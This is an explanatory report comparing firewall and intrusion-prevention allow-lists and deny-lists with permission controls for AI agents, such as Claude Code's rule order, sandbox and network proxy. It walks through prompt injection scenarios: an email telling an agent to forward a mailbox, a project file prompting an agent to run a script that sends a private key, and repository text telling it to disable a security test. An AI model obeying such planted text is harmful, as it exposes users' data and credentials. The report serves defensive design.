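# Allow-lists and deny-lists in network intrusion prevention, and whether their failures recur in permission lists for AI agents

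## What are allow-lists and deny-lists, and what is being compared?

An allow-list is a list of what a computer system permits or trusts, and a deny-list is a list of what it forbids. Network administrators have long used both to control which traffic enters or leaves an organization's computers. AI systems now run commands, send messages and edit files for their users, and developers restrict those actions with similar lists. Older technical writing uses the terms "whitelist" and "blacklist". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has replaced them with "allow list" and "deny list" across its guidance, according to CodePath, a computing education nonprofit.

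### Firewalls and intrusion prevention

Computers on a network exchange data in small units called packets. Each packet has a header, which contains addressing information, and usually a payload, which is the data itself. A port is a number in the header that identifies one application on a machine; mail, for example, normally goes to port 25. A protocol is an agreed format for one kind of exchange, such as HTTP for web pages. A flow is a single communication session between two machines and can include many packets.

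A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks, most often between an organization's own network and the internet. Its basic component, the packet filter, checks each packet against rules about source and destination addresses, protocol, ports and direction of travel. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009), from the US standards agency NIST, packet filters do not examine a packet's content, so a rule that opens port 25 admits a mail message whatever it contains. Many newer firewalls also examine content, and some include intrusion prevention.

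An intrusion detection system watches activity on a network or a machine for signs of attack and alerts an administrator. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) does the same and also tries to stop the attack. Its ability to stop one depends largely on where its sensor sits. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) distinguishes inline sensors, which traffic must pass through, from passive sensors, which receive only a copy. An inline sensor can drop a packet, but a passive one usually cannot reliably keep the original from reaching its destination, so organizations that want prevention generally put the sensor inline.

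Neither kind of system is fully accurate. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags or blocks, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Scarfone and Mell observe that reducing one usually increases the other, and that many organizations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Someone then has to sort through the alarms, and reducing that work is one reason intrusion prevention systems use allow-lists.

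### What happens to an item on no list

A list determines only what happens to the items on it. The default policy covers items that match no rule, which default-allow lets through and default-deny blocks.

Suppose only six outside machines have ever contacted a company's file server. Four belong to suppliers, and two have tried to break in. One administrator writes a deny-list that names the two attackers and lets everything else through. Another writes an allow-list that names the four suppliers and blocks everything else. The two lists give identical results for these six machines. When a seventh machine connects, the deny-list lets it in and the allow-list keeps it out, although neither administrator has made a decision about it. Blocking the machine is a false positive if it belongs to a new supplier, and letting it in is a false negative if it belongs to a new attacker.

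In general, let K be the set of known items and G the harmless ones among them. The allow-list permits an item x exactly when x is in G. The deny-list permits x exactly when x is not in K \ G, the set of known items that are not harmless. The two lists agree on every x in K, but for every x outside K, the allow-list blocks x and the deny-list permits it. The lists therefore differ only on items that nobody has classified, and the difference matters more the more often such items appear.

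The seventh machine belongs on what NIST's online glossary calls a *graylist*, a list of items that nobody has yet established as benign or malicious and that need more information before they can move to one of the other lists. The category is useful for keeping records, but an inline device still has to pass or block the packet before that information is available.

Official guidance mostly favors blocking traffic that no rule covers. The *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* recommend "deny by default" because hosts, protocols and applications keep changing, so a list of forbidden traffic is always in danger of becoming outdated. NIST Special Publication 800-171 also requires this approach, which it calls "deny all, permit by exception". The *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the US Defense Information Systems Agency, requires a default "Deny" policy for traffic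 between network zones.

In practice, a single firewall may run close to default-deny for incoming traffic and close to default-allow for outgoing traffic. The NIST firewall guidelines recommend default-deny for incoming TCP and UDP traffic, the two main ways of carrying application data, but note that organizations generally apply looser policies to outgoing traffic because staff use services on millions of outside machines.

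### Two meanings of "allow-list"

So far an allow-list has meant a list under which everything unlisted is blocked, but in intrusion prevention the term often means something else. Scarfone and Mell define a whitelist as "a list of discrete entities that are known to be benign", and say it is typically used to reduce false positives from trusted machines, usually one protocol at a time. For example, a company might scan its own servers for weaknesses every night. An IPS will tend to flag the scan as an attack, so an administrator can whitelist the scanner's address to stop the false alarms. The IPS still inspects traffic from every other machine and lets it through unless it detects a problem.

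As Scarfone and Mell define it, a blacklist is a list of entities already linked to malicious activity, such as hosts, port numbers, usernames, web addresses or filenames. The IPS can block anything that matches or just give the alert a higher priority. Some systems also add recent attackers' addresses automatically and block them temporarily. Most traffic in such a system is on neither the whitelist nor the blacklist and goes through ordinary inspection, so the two lists are not opposites. These definitions are nearly twenty years old, but no later edition has replaced them. NIST issued a draft revision of Scarfone and Mell in 2012, retired it without a final version, and said in 2022 that it would announce any work on new guidance.

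A list of this kind is an exemption list, whose entries skip a check. A default-deny firewall uses an exclusive allow-list, which lets only listed items through. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) uses "whitelist" in the exclusive sense, for a list of authorized programs that controls which software may run on a machine. Scarfone thus co-wrote two NIST guides that use "whitelist" differently. NIST's glossary entry for *whitelist* also has more than one definition. One adapts the 2007 wording and requires an item to be both "known to be benign" and approved for use, while another covers items "authorized to be present or active" on a system, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what happens to an unlisted item.

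The two differ in what happens when the list is empty. An empty exclusive allow-list lets nothing through, while an empty exemption list means that every check applies to everyone and the system is as strict as its other rules make it.

They also fail differently. If an administrator forgets to list a legitimate machine, an exclusive allow-list locks it out and its owner complains, whereas an exemption list only leaves it subject to inspection and perhaps a false alarm. The exemption list is the more dangerous of the two when an attacker takes over a listed machine, because it removes inspection and the attack may leave no alert. An exclusive allow-list lets that attacker in, but an IPS behind the firewall can still inspect the traffic. If the attacker uses an unfamiliar machine, an exclusive allow-list blocks it, while an exemption list has no effect and only the checks behind it can stop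 the attack.

Evidence about one kind of allow-list is therefore weak evidence about the other. An IPS can use either kind; Suricata, an open-source IPS, for example, also offers a default-deny mode. The rest of this report uses "exclusive allow-list" and "exemption list" wherever the difference matters.

### Two principles from 1975

The argument for denying access by default is older than firewalls. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles for controlling access to stored information, and two of them apply directly to allow-lists and deny-lists.

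Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. They argue that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some objects, and that denying access to those is safer. Basing access on permission also makes mistakes easier to notice, though not necessarily fewer. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon reports it, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to admit someone it should not, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument supports only exclusive allow-lists, because a mistaken entry in an exemption list may also go unnoticed.

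Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since then. Networks break this principle when traffic can bypass the checks. The NIST firewall guidelines describe organizations that are supposed to have one entrance to their network but have added others ad hoc, sometimes against their own policy. Traffic that the main firewall would block can then come in by another route, however good the firewall's list is.

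Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not absolute rules. Refusal is safe only in a limited sense, since blocking a payment or losing a medical message also does harm. Still, the two principles separate two easily confused questions: what the system does with an unlisted item, and whether it checks every item against the list.

### From packets to an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with stated arguments. It uses one call to search the mailbox,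 others to retrieve messages and another to write the file. The model only produces the requests. The software around it, called the harness, carries them out or refuses them, which makes it a natural place for a list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has allow rules for commands that may run without the user's approval. One of the emails might contain a sentence telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Prompt injection is text like this, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions.

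A tool call corresponds to a network packet, the harness to the firewall or IPS, and function names and arguments to addresses and ports. The parallel is loose in several respects that affect how far the network experience applies to agents.

One difference is the kind of item being listed. A port number has 65,536 possible values, and an administrator can list the few that a server needs. The arguments of a tool call may be free text, such as an email body or a line of code, so the exact call has often never occurred before. A usable list therefore needs patterns broad enough to cover new calls, and each pattern also covers some calls that its author did not have in mind. Lists are even harder to write for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write security policies at that level, because a click carries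 so little information about what it will do. They argue more generally that enforcing policy at the tool call can leave some actions unchecked, since agents lack the well-established layers that separate a program from the operating system and the network.

The right contents of the list also change with the task. A firewall administrator can list what a mail server needs and leave the rule in place for months. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that a job is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write, so an exclusive allow-list that was right for the first task now permits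 too much.

Network rules rely heavily on where traffic comes from, even though attackers can forge addresses. After a successful prompt injection, however, the harmful tool call comes from the user's own agent, through the same channel as every legitimate call. Developers also can't simply forbid agents to act on instructions they find while working, because an agent has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use it, and a user who wants a summary of one issue may be glad if the agent follows a reference to another. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from an attack by the source of the new instruction and the size of the change it causes, but a function's name shows neither.

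None of this shows that lists work worse for agents than for networks. A harness can refuse a call as firmly as a firewall drops a packet, and a short, exclusive allow-list of harmless functions may leave little that an injected instruction can do. But network defenders have learned to expect four kinds of failure: some attacks are too new to be on any list, some get through because the checker misinterprets them, some use only what the list permits, and a strict list takes a lot of work to keep correct. The question is which of these failures recur when the listed items are an agent's actions.

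## How does an intrusion prevention system apply its lists?

A web request reaches an intrusion prevention system as one or more packets, and most rules about web traffic can't apply until the system has reassembled the request. Suricata is a convenient example because its developer, the nonprofit Open Information Security Foundation, documents each step, and because it can run an exclusive allow-list, an exemption list and a deny-list.

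### From packets to a verdict

Suppose a browser requests a page over unencrypted HTTP. The sample request in Suricata's *HTTP Keywords* has the method GET, the path `/index.html`, the host `suricata.io` and a User-Agent header, in which the client reports its software as `Mozilla/5.0`. An inline sensor holds each packet of the exchange until it has determined whether to let the packet through.

Suricata first decodes the packet, extracting the addresses, protocol and ports from its headers. It then assigns the packet to a flow, or starts a new flow, so that later decisions can depend on earlier packets. HTTP usually runs over TCP, which numbers the bytes it carries because packets can arrive late, twice or out of order. Suricata uses these numbers to reassemble the bytes into a continuous stream. An HTTP parser can then pick out the method, path and headers.

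The parser puts these into named buffers such as `http.method` and `http.uri`, and rules search the buffers instead of the raw packet. Suricata's *Rules Format* describes a buffer's contents as an interpretation, because Suricata has combined packets and removed anomalous content to produce them. A correct list can therefore give a wrong result if the web server interprets the same bytes differently.

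Suricata also matches rules in a set order, described in *Rule Processing*. Rules that concern only IP addresses come first, followed by rules about packets and their payloads, and then rules about application transactions, such as an HTTP request and its response. To save time, Suricata checks address-only rules once in each direction of a flow, on the first packet. When a transaction rule can match depends on how much the parser has processed. For example, a rule about the request path can match once the request line is complete, even if the body has not arrived.

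Suricata then forwards or drops the packet. In ordinary IPS mode, a packet that matches no rule goes through, so the policy is default-allow. Scarfone and Mell describe other responses that some systems offer, such as reconfiguring a firewall to block the attacker, or removing an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest.

When the parser fails, the system has nothing reliable to match, so it follows a separate setting called the exception policy. Suricata can drop the packet or the whole flow, or let the flow continue without further inspection. An administrator therefore chooses two defaults, one for traffic that is on no list and another for traffic that the system couldn't parse.

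Encryption limits what the parser can extract. HTTPS encrypts HTTP traffic with the protocol TLS, so a sensor without the keys can't read the method or path. It can often still read the name of the requested server, because the client normally sends that name unencrypted in its first message. According to Fajardini (2026), in *SuriCon 2026 Community discussion*, the features under review for Suricata 9.0 include support for traffic that a separate proxy has already decrypted.

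### What a signature rule contains

Suricata's documentation uses "rule" and "signature" almost interchangeably. The sample rule in *Rules Format* raises an alert when a machine inside the network sends a GET request with "rule" in its path. The rule's main parts are as follows.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert` | The action to take if everything else matches |
| `http` | The protocol, whichever port carries it |
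| `$HOME_NET any` | The source: any port on one of the organization's own addresses |
| `->` | The direction: from source to destination only |
| `$EXTERNAL_NET any` | The destination: any port on an outside address |
| `flow:established,to_server` | The connection is open and the client is sending |
| `http.method; content:"GET"` | The method contains "GET" |
| `http.uri; content:"rule"` | The path contains "rule" |
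| `sid:123; rev:1` | The rule's identifying number and revision |

Every condition has to hold for the rule to match. A `content` condition matches its text anywhere in the buffer, so this rule also matches `/rules.html` and `/overruled`. A rule writer who wants an exact match can add a condition on the length. The sample rule in *HTTP Keywords*, for example, requires the path to contain `/index.html` and to be exactly 11 bytes long.

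An `alert` rule makes Suricata log the match without blocking the packet. A `drop` rule makes it discard the packet and log an alert, and a `reject` rule also makes it send the sender an error message. Inspection doesn't necessarily end when a packet matches one of these rules. In Amazon Web Services' firewall service, which accepts Suricata rules, a packet can match an alert rule and then a drop rule, or the reverse, according to the documentation.

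A set of drop rules is a deny-list of traffic patterns, whereas the file server's deny-list in the earlier example contained addresses. Most users install rulesets written by others, according to Suricata's documentation. The rule writers have therefore usually never examined the network that the deny-list protects, and they have to describe attacks in terms that apply to almost any network.

### How a pass rule creates an exemption

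A `pass` rule stops further inspection and normally takes precedence over the other actions. When rules are processed in order of action type, AWS lists that order as pass, drop, reject, alert. A packet that matches both a pass rule and a drop rule therefore goes through, and Suricata doesn't scan the other packets in that flow. In Cisco's *Intrusion Rule Header Action*, pass rules also override alert rules by default.

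A pass rule is an entry in an exemption list, like the one for the company's nightly vulnerability scanner. It is not always obvious how much traffic a pass rule exempts. According to an open entry in Suricata's issue tracker, it may cover one packet or an entire TCP connection, and "there may be other special, undocumented cases".

Administrators have also tried to build an exclusive allow-list out of these actions, by passing the traffic they want and dropping everything else. *Rule Processing* describes a real case with three rules. Two passed TCP packets on ports 80 and 443, but only those sent before the connection was fully open, and the third dropped all IP traffic. The drop rule concerned only addresses, so Suricata checked it only on the first packet in each direction, where the pass rules took precedence. As a result, outbound connections that the administrator expected the drop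 rule to stop went through.

If the aim was to permit only those two ports, deleting the condition about unopened connections fixes the ruleset, because each pass rule then covers the whole flow. But the corrected ruleset has another weakness, because its pass rules both permit the traffic on those ports and exempt it from every signature, which are the functions of two different lists. Suricata's documentation recommends firewall mode as a simpler solution.

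### Signatures, anomalies and protocol states

Scarfone and Mell distinguish three detection methods, and most products combine them. Signature-based detection compares a unit of activity, such as a packet or log entry, with patterns of known threats. One of their example signatures matches an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called `freepics.exe`. If the attacker renames the attachment `freepics2.exe`, the signature no longer matches.

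In their account, signature-based detection can't connect a request with its response or remember earlier requests. Current rule languages can do more. Suricata 8, for example, introduced rules that match a request and its response together.

Anomaly-based detection compares activity with a profile of normal activity, which the system builds during a training period of days or sometimes weeks. If web traffic normally takes up 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, a much larger share triggers an alert. The profile somewhat resembles an allow-list compiled from past traffic, with statistical thresholds instead of exact entries. This method can detect attacks that have no signature, but it often produces many false positives.

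Stateful protocol analysis compares traffic with a model of how a protocol should work. The system's vendor supplies these models and bases them mainly on published standards, whereas anomaly profiles are specific to one network or machine. Scarfone and Mell's example is FTP, a protocol for transferring files. Before login, a user should do little more than ask for help or supply a username and password. After login, the user may normally issue any of several dozen commands, most of which would be suspicious before login.

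The list therefore depends on the state of the session. A command is acceptable only if it is expected in the current state, so the same command can be acceptable at one point in a session and not at another. A single list for the whole session would have to include every command a user needs after login, and would therefore permit those commands before login too. To track the state correctly, the system must also parse the server's replies, because only a reply's status code shows whether the login succeeded.

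The model can also set limits on individual commands. If usernames have at most 20 characters, a 1,000-character username is suspicious, especially if it contains binary data. But tracking many sessions at once takes a lot of computing power. The method also can't detect attacks that stay within acceptable protocol behavior, such as overloading a server with a rapid series of individually harmless commands.

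### Suricata's firewall mode

Suricata 8 introduced firewall mode in July 2025 as an experimental feature. The mode combines a state-dependent list with default-deny. Manev and Leblond, in *Suricata 8*, trace it to feedback from AWS and others, who were already using IPS mode as a firewall although it was not designed for that.

Suricata's firewall mode is still experimental, according to the current version of its *Firewall Mode Design*. Version 8 was still receiving updates in late October 2026, when CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Suricata* (2026), a French government security notice, reported fixes in release 8.0.8. A December 2025 roadmap from Suricata (2025) listed comprehensive tests of the firewall rules as work in progress for version 9.0. The developers have also renamed the TLS states in Manev and Leblond's sample rules, so early users may have to rewrite their own rules.

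Firewall rules have their own files and their own action, `accept`. Each rule must name the point where it applies, which Suricata calls a hook. For application protocols, a hook corresponds to a state such as "request line" or "request headers". Suricata infers this point for ordinary rules, which leads to edge cases that are "not acceptable in a firewall ruleset", according to the design page. Suricata evaluates the firewall rules for each state in the order they appear in the file.

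Every `accept` must also have a scope:

| Action | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| `accept:hook` | The current state only; later stages still apply |
| `accept:tx` | The current transaction, such as a request and its response |
| `accept:packet` | The current packet |
| `accept:flow` | The rest of the flow |

The scope of a transaction varies by protocol. For DNS, which translates names into addresses, Suricata treats the query and the answer as separate transactions, so accepting the query with `accept:tx` doesn't accept the answer. Firewall rules can also drop a packet or a flow. Unlike ordinary drop rules, they don't generate an alert unless the administrator adds one.

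After decoding, reassembly and parsing, the main stages run in this order:

1. The packet filter applies firewall rules to every packet. Its default is to drop the packet.
2. Packet threat detection applies ordinary IPS rules. Its default is to let the packet continue.
3. The application filter applies firewall rules to each protocol state. Its default is to drop the current packet and the rest of the flow.
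4. Application threat detection applies ordinary IPS rules to the parsed content. Its default is to let the traffic through.

Two smaller sets of firewall rules can run before Suricata updates its records of the flow and the stream, and both accept traffic by default. A drop in the application filter takes effect immediately, but application threat detection can still drop traffic that the filter accepts. Suricata queues drops from the threat-detection stages until the end, because other settings, such as limits on how often a rule may act, can still change them.

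The default also applies to traffic that an administrator may not have considered. Suricata can work as a bridge, which joins two parts of the same network. In this mode, the default drop covers protocols other than IP, including ARP, which machines use to find the hardware address that goes with a local IP address. Machines on opposite sides of the bridge then can't find each other, even if the ruleset permits their web traffic. The administrator has to allow ARP with a rule that begins `accept:packet arp:all`.

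Default-deny can also cause problems when the software changes. If a new version of Suricata divides a protocol into more states, an existing ruleset has no rule for the additional state, and traffic stops there. Suricata's *Feature #7701*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, gives this as one reason to let some states accept by default. Administrators can now set a default policy for all traffic, for one protocol or for a single state, and the most specific setting takes precedence. Because they can set the general default to accept, a system in firewall mode no longer necessarily blocks everything unlisted.

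### One HTTP exchange, state by state

Suricata's *Firewall Ruleset Examples* includes a ruleset that permits HTTP if the method is GET or POST, the User-Agent is "curl" (a command-line program that fetches web pages), and the response has status code 200 (success). The first rule accepts TCP packets to and from port 80 at the packet filter, and Suricata's stream tracking and exception policies ensure that each connection opens properly. Thirteen more rules cover the 12 states of an HTTP exchange.

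| State | What the rules accept |
|---|---|
| `request_started` | Everything |
| `request_line` | A method containing "GET" or "POST" |
| `request_headers` | A User-Agent containing "curl" |
| `request_body` | Everything |
| `request_trailer` | Everything |
| `request_complete` | Everything |
| `response_started` | Everything |
| `response_line` | A status code containing "200" |
| `response_headers` | Everything |
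| `response_body` | Everything |
| `response_trailer` | Everything |
| `response_complete` | Everything |

A GET request from curl first passes `request_started`, where the rule only lets traffic through before the request line is complete. At `request_line`, the method matches one of two rules. At `request_headers`, Suricata finds "curl", and the remaining request states accept any traffic. The server replies with status 200, which satisfies `response_line`, and the page passes through the other response states.

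The browser request from the start of the section gets past `request_line` because its method is also GET. No rule at `request_headers` accepts `Mozilla/5.0`, so the default policy drops the packet and the rest of the flow. A DELETE request, which asks a server to remove something, fails earlier, at `request_line`. Blocking these requests doesn't require a rule against browsers or DELETE.

If curl requests a page that doesn't exist, the server replies with status 404 and Suricata drops the reply at `response_line`. By then the server has received the request. That hardly matters for a missing page, but a POST request may have changed data on the server before producing an error, and dropping the reply doesn't undo the change. A condition on the response therefore controls what the client receives but can't prevent what the request does.

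Four of the 13 HTTP rules contain a condition. The other nine accept a state unconditionally. The ruleset doesn't work without them because Suricata evaluates every state at least once, so even a request with no body needs a rule for `request_body`. The documentation gives a shorter version that replaces these nine rules with default accept policies. It also adds an alert to the default drop in the three states that have conditions, so the administrator can see what the ruleset has blocked.

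The conditions are looser than the description suggests. The User-Agent only has to contain "curl", which an attacker can add because each client writes its own header. The rules also place no limit on the path or on the content of a POST request.

For encrypted traffic, the same documentation shows an allow-list of server names. A single rule can accept a TLS connection whose first message contains the server name `suricata.io` or `oisf.net`, and the default policy drops the others. A longer version spells out every state. If the first message arrives in fragments, the ruleset has to let the earlier ones through, because the name isn't available until the last. If the complete message contains no name, the default policy drops the flow.

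### Why run both kinds of list in series

In ordinary IPS mode, the system applies a deny-list that blocks only traffic that matches a drop signature and that no pass rule exempts. In firewall mode, the firewall rules first act as an exclusive allow-list, and the traffic they accept must then get past the same deny-list. Neither a signature nor an exemption can restore traffic that the firewall rules have dropped.

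This arrangement also separates permitting a connection from exempting it from the signatures, which the earlier pass rules did together. In firewall mode, `pass` is only a secondary action and affects only threat detection. `accept:flow` permits a connection but leaves it subject to the signatures, and adding `pass:flow`, as in `accept:flow,pass:flow`, exempts it from them.

In the HTTP example, the allow-list blocks whole categories of traffic, such as other methods and ports, even if no known attack uses them. It does not block a malicious POST request with "curl" in its User-Agent. A signature can block that request if someone has already described the attack. Otherwise, the request gets past both lists. The allow-list also reduces the range of attacks that only signatures can stop.

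The order of the stages affects what administrators can learn from their logs. Suricata treats the firewall and threat detection as if they were separate programs, so a packet that the firewall drops counts as blocked by the firewall and never appears in the IPS statistics. No later signature runs on the packet, so the log may not show which attack, if any, it belonged to. Administrators who want a record of blocked traffic need to add alerts to the firewall's rules or default policies.

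Default-deny also makes some of Suricata's own faults easier to notice. In a June newsletter from Suricata (2026), lead developer Victor Julien called a default drop mode "quite unforgiving" and said it had helped the team find blind spots and weaknesses in the general code. A parser error that only causes a missed alert in ordinary mode can break a legitimate connection in firewall mode, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mechanisms that grant permission. Julien said the resulting fixes also benefit the detection and prevention modes.

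## How are an AI agent's permitted actions enforced?

Suricata applies all its lists in one program that every packet has to pass through. An agent's action starts with the prompt and the tools offered to the model, then goes through the harness to programs on the user's machine that may open files or connect to the internet. A developer can set a limit at any of these points, but the information available to enforce it differs at each one.

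### Five places to set a limit

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. One of the project's files contains an injected instruction to run `report.py`, a script that reads the developer's private login key and sends it to a stranger's server.

The prompt is the earliest place to limit an agent's actions. The developer can write "never send credentials anywhere", and a rule in ordinary language like this covers actions that nobody has thought to list. But an injected instruction also reaches the model as text, and the model may follow it instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a prompt does not enforce a policy, because enforcement needs a component outside the model that can refuse or change a tool call. The paper also says that training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, which leaves fewer for the outside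 checks to stop.

Permitted actions can next be enforced through the set of tools. The harness gives the model a description of each tool it may use, and if none of them runs commands, the agent can't run `report.py`. It can't run the test either, because this limit applies to a whole tool rather than to particular uses of it. Hiding a tool is also not enough by itself, because injected text can include the name of a tool the model was never shown. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden tool still needs a check if it remains callable.

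The harness can also check the tool name and arguments of each call as it arrives. It can permit `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and refuse `git push`, which uploads code. But if the call is `python report.py`, the text of the command doesn't show what the script will do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules about files cover its own file tools and the file commands it recognizes, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens files itself.

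A sandbox does cover the script, because the operating system applies the limit to a program and everything it starts, whatever the original command looked like. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only inside the working directory, the folder where the agent is working. The command can read almost the whole computer, though, so `report.py` could still read the key unless the developer has denied access to it. The operating system also has no information about why a program is accessing a file, so it can't distinguish an injected script that overwrites the project's source code from a legitimate edit.

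The sandbox also has gaps. It covers shell commands, but Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside it and depend on the permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The agent may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Administrators can turn off both behaviors.

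The last place to enforce permissions is the network exit. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code connect to the internet through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, which checks the requested hostname against a list of permitted domains. If the stranger's server isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the connection and the key stays on the machine. But the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't tell whether a command is downloading from a permitted site or uploading the key to it. Anthropic warns that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com` can allow data to be sent out. Suricata's allow-list of TLS server names has the same weakness.

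| Place | What the limit can use | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task, the conversation and rules in ordinary language | Any means of stopping a call that the model makes anyway |
| Tool set | The name and description of each tool | The arguments of a particular call |
| Harness | The tool's name and arguments | What a program does after it starts |
| Sandbox | The files and connections that a program tries to open | The reason for the access, and any tool that runs outside the sandbox |
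| Network exit | The name of the destination | The content of encrypted traffic |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, explains that the system an action affects can also enforce limits on it. For example, a payment service can enforce its own spending threshold regardless of which agent sends the request. The guide recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. It also warns that a harness doesn't isolate an agent by itself, because isolation depends on the environment in which the agent runs.

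OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a developer asks an agent to fix a parser bug and the repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in this case. Repository policies should block the unsafe changes, and the agent should be allowed to propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still attempt the harmful change, but the change doesn't reach production.

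### Claude Code's order of evaluation

Allow rules and deny rules for agents mostly belong to the harness, and their effect depends on the order in which it applies them. Anthropic documents the order for Claude Code in its guide to the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software. When the model requests a tool, Claude Code takes up to six steps:

1. It runs any hooks, which are scripts that the developer has supplied for checking calls. A hook can deny the call. If a hook approves the call, the deny and ask rules still apply.
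2. It checks the deny rules. A match ends the process with a refusal.
3. It checks the ask rules. A match sends the call for confirmation, even in the most permissive mode.
4. It applies the permission mode, a general setting for the session. Some modes approve the call here, and others pass it on.
5. It checks the allow rules. A match approves the call. Calls that need no approval also go ahead at this step.
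6. It sends whatever remains to a callback, a function in the developer's own program that accepts or refuses the call. In an interactive session, the user gets a prompt instead.

Claude Code applies deny rules before allow rules, whereas in Suricata a pass rule usually overrides a drop rule. If a user denies every command that begins with `aws` and allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code still refuses `aws s3 ls`. A carelessly written allow rule therefore can't override a deny rule, but users also can't make a narrow exception to a broad one.

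A deny rule can also act before the harness check. If it names a whole tool, such as `Bash`, which runs shell commands, Claude Code removes the tool from the model's context. A rule for part of a tool, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls when the model makes them, though such patterns may not match real shell commands reliably.

Claude Code can read rules from several settings files, and a deny rule in any of them overrides an allow rule in the others. When a project written by someone else includes its own rules, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately, because they can only restrict the agent, but it doesn't apply the allow rules until the user has chosen to trust the folder. Otherwise a downloaded project could grant permissions to the agent that opens it.

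Users can install add-on code called mods, and a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. The reliability of deny rules on an individual's own machine therefore depends on the mods installed there. If the machine has managed settings or the user is logged in through one of those plans, the refusal stands by default.

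Allow rules can accidentally weaken other checks. Because an allow rule approves a call at step 5, the call never reaches the callback at step 6. Suppose a developer writes a callback that refuses to read confidential files, then adds `Read` to the allow-list to reduce prompts. The callback no longer runs for those reads, so the confidential files lose that protection. Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit prints a warning when it detects this arrangement. Suricata's pass rules could bypass its signatures in the same way. In Claude Code, developers can avoid this problem by putting the check in a hook, which runs before the rules and therefore also covers calls that the rules approve.

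### One allow-list under three modes

The table compares what happens to five calls under three permission modes when an agent's allow-list contains only `Read` and there are no hooks, deny rules or ask rules. Claude Code already lets an agent read files in its working directory, so the `Read` entry matters mainly for files elsewhere.

| Call | `default` | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|
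| Read a file outside the working directory | Approved by the allow rule | Approved by the allow rule | Approved by the mode |
| List the working directory with `ls` | Runs without approval | Runs without approval | Runs without approval |
| Start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the work | Runs without approval | Runs without approval | Runs without approval |
| Edit a source file | Sent to the callback | Refused | Approved by the mode |
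| Run `npm test` | Sent to the callback | Refused | Approved by the mode |

The last two calls are on no list and need approval. In `default` mode, which interactive sessions label "Manual", they match nothing by step 5, so a person or a callback decides. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code skips the callback and refuses them. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves them at step 4, before it reaches the allow rules, so the allow list has no effect. Anthropic's guide warns that a developer who allows only `Read` and chooses `bypassPermissions` has also let the agent run commands and write files.

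In every mode, Claude Code withholds automatic approval from a few actions, such as a command it recognizes as deleting the user's home directory. Deny rules, ask rules and hooks also still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a developer who wants to use that mode but block some tools has to write a deny-list.

Leaving aside hooks, ask rules and those exceptions, sets can describe the three modes. Let A be the calls that match an allow rule, D the calls that match a deny rule, N the calls that need no approval, and C the calls that the callback would accept. Then the agent may make these calls:

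- in `dontAsk` mode, (A ∪ N) \ D
- in `default` mode, (A ∪ N ∪ C) \ D
- in `bypassPermissions` mode, every call outside D

In `default` mode, if the callback would have accepted a call anyway, adding that call to A changes only whether Claude Code has to ask. The allow rules are then an exemption list that lets calls skip the request for approval. In `bypassPermissions` mode, A doesn't appear in the expression, and the policy is a deny-list that allows calls by default. Leaving a call off A keeps it from running only in `dontAsk` mode, and only if the call isn't in N.

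Even `dontAsk`, the strictest of the three modes, still permits N \ D when A is empty, whereas an empty exclusive allow-list would permit nothing. According to Anthropic, N includes file reads in the working directory, the tool that starts subagents, and a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `cat`, `grep` and `find` in their harmless forms. Developers can't edit that built-in set, but they can block commands in it with deny rules. An agent with only `Read` on its list can therefore also search the project and delegate work to subagents.

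`default` mode also needs an approver. If a program supplies no callback or other approver, every call that needs approval is refused, so the allow-list works much as it would under `dontAsk`. If another developer later adds a callback that accepts everything, the same list stops restricting anything, even though nobody has edited it.

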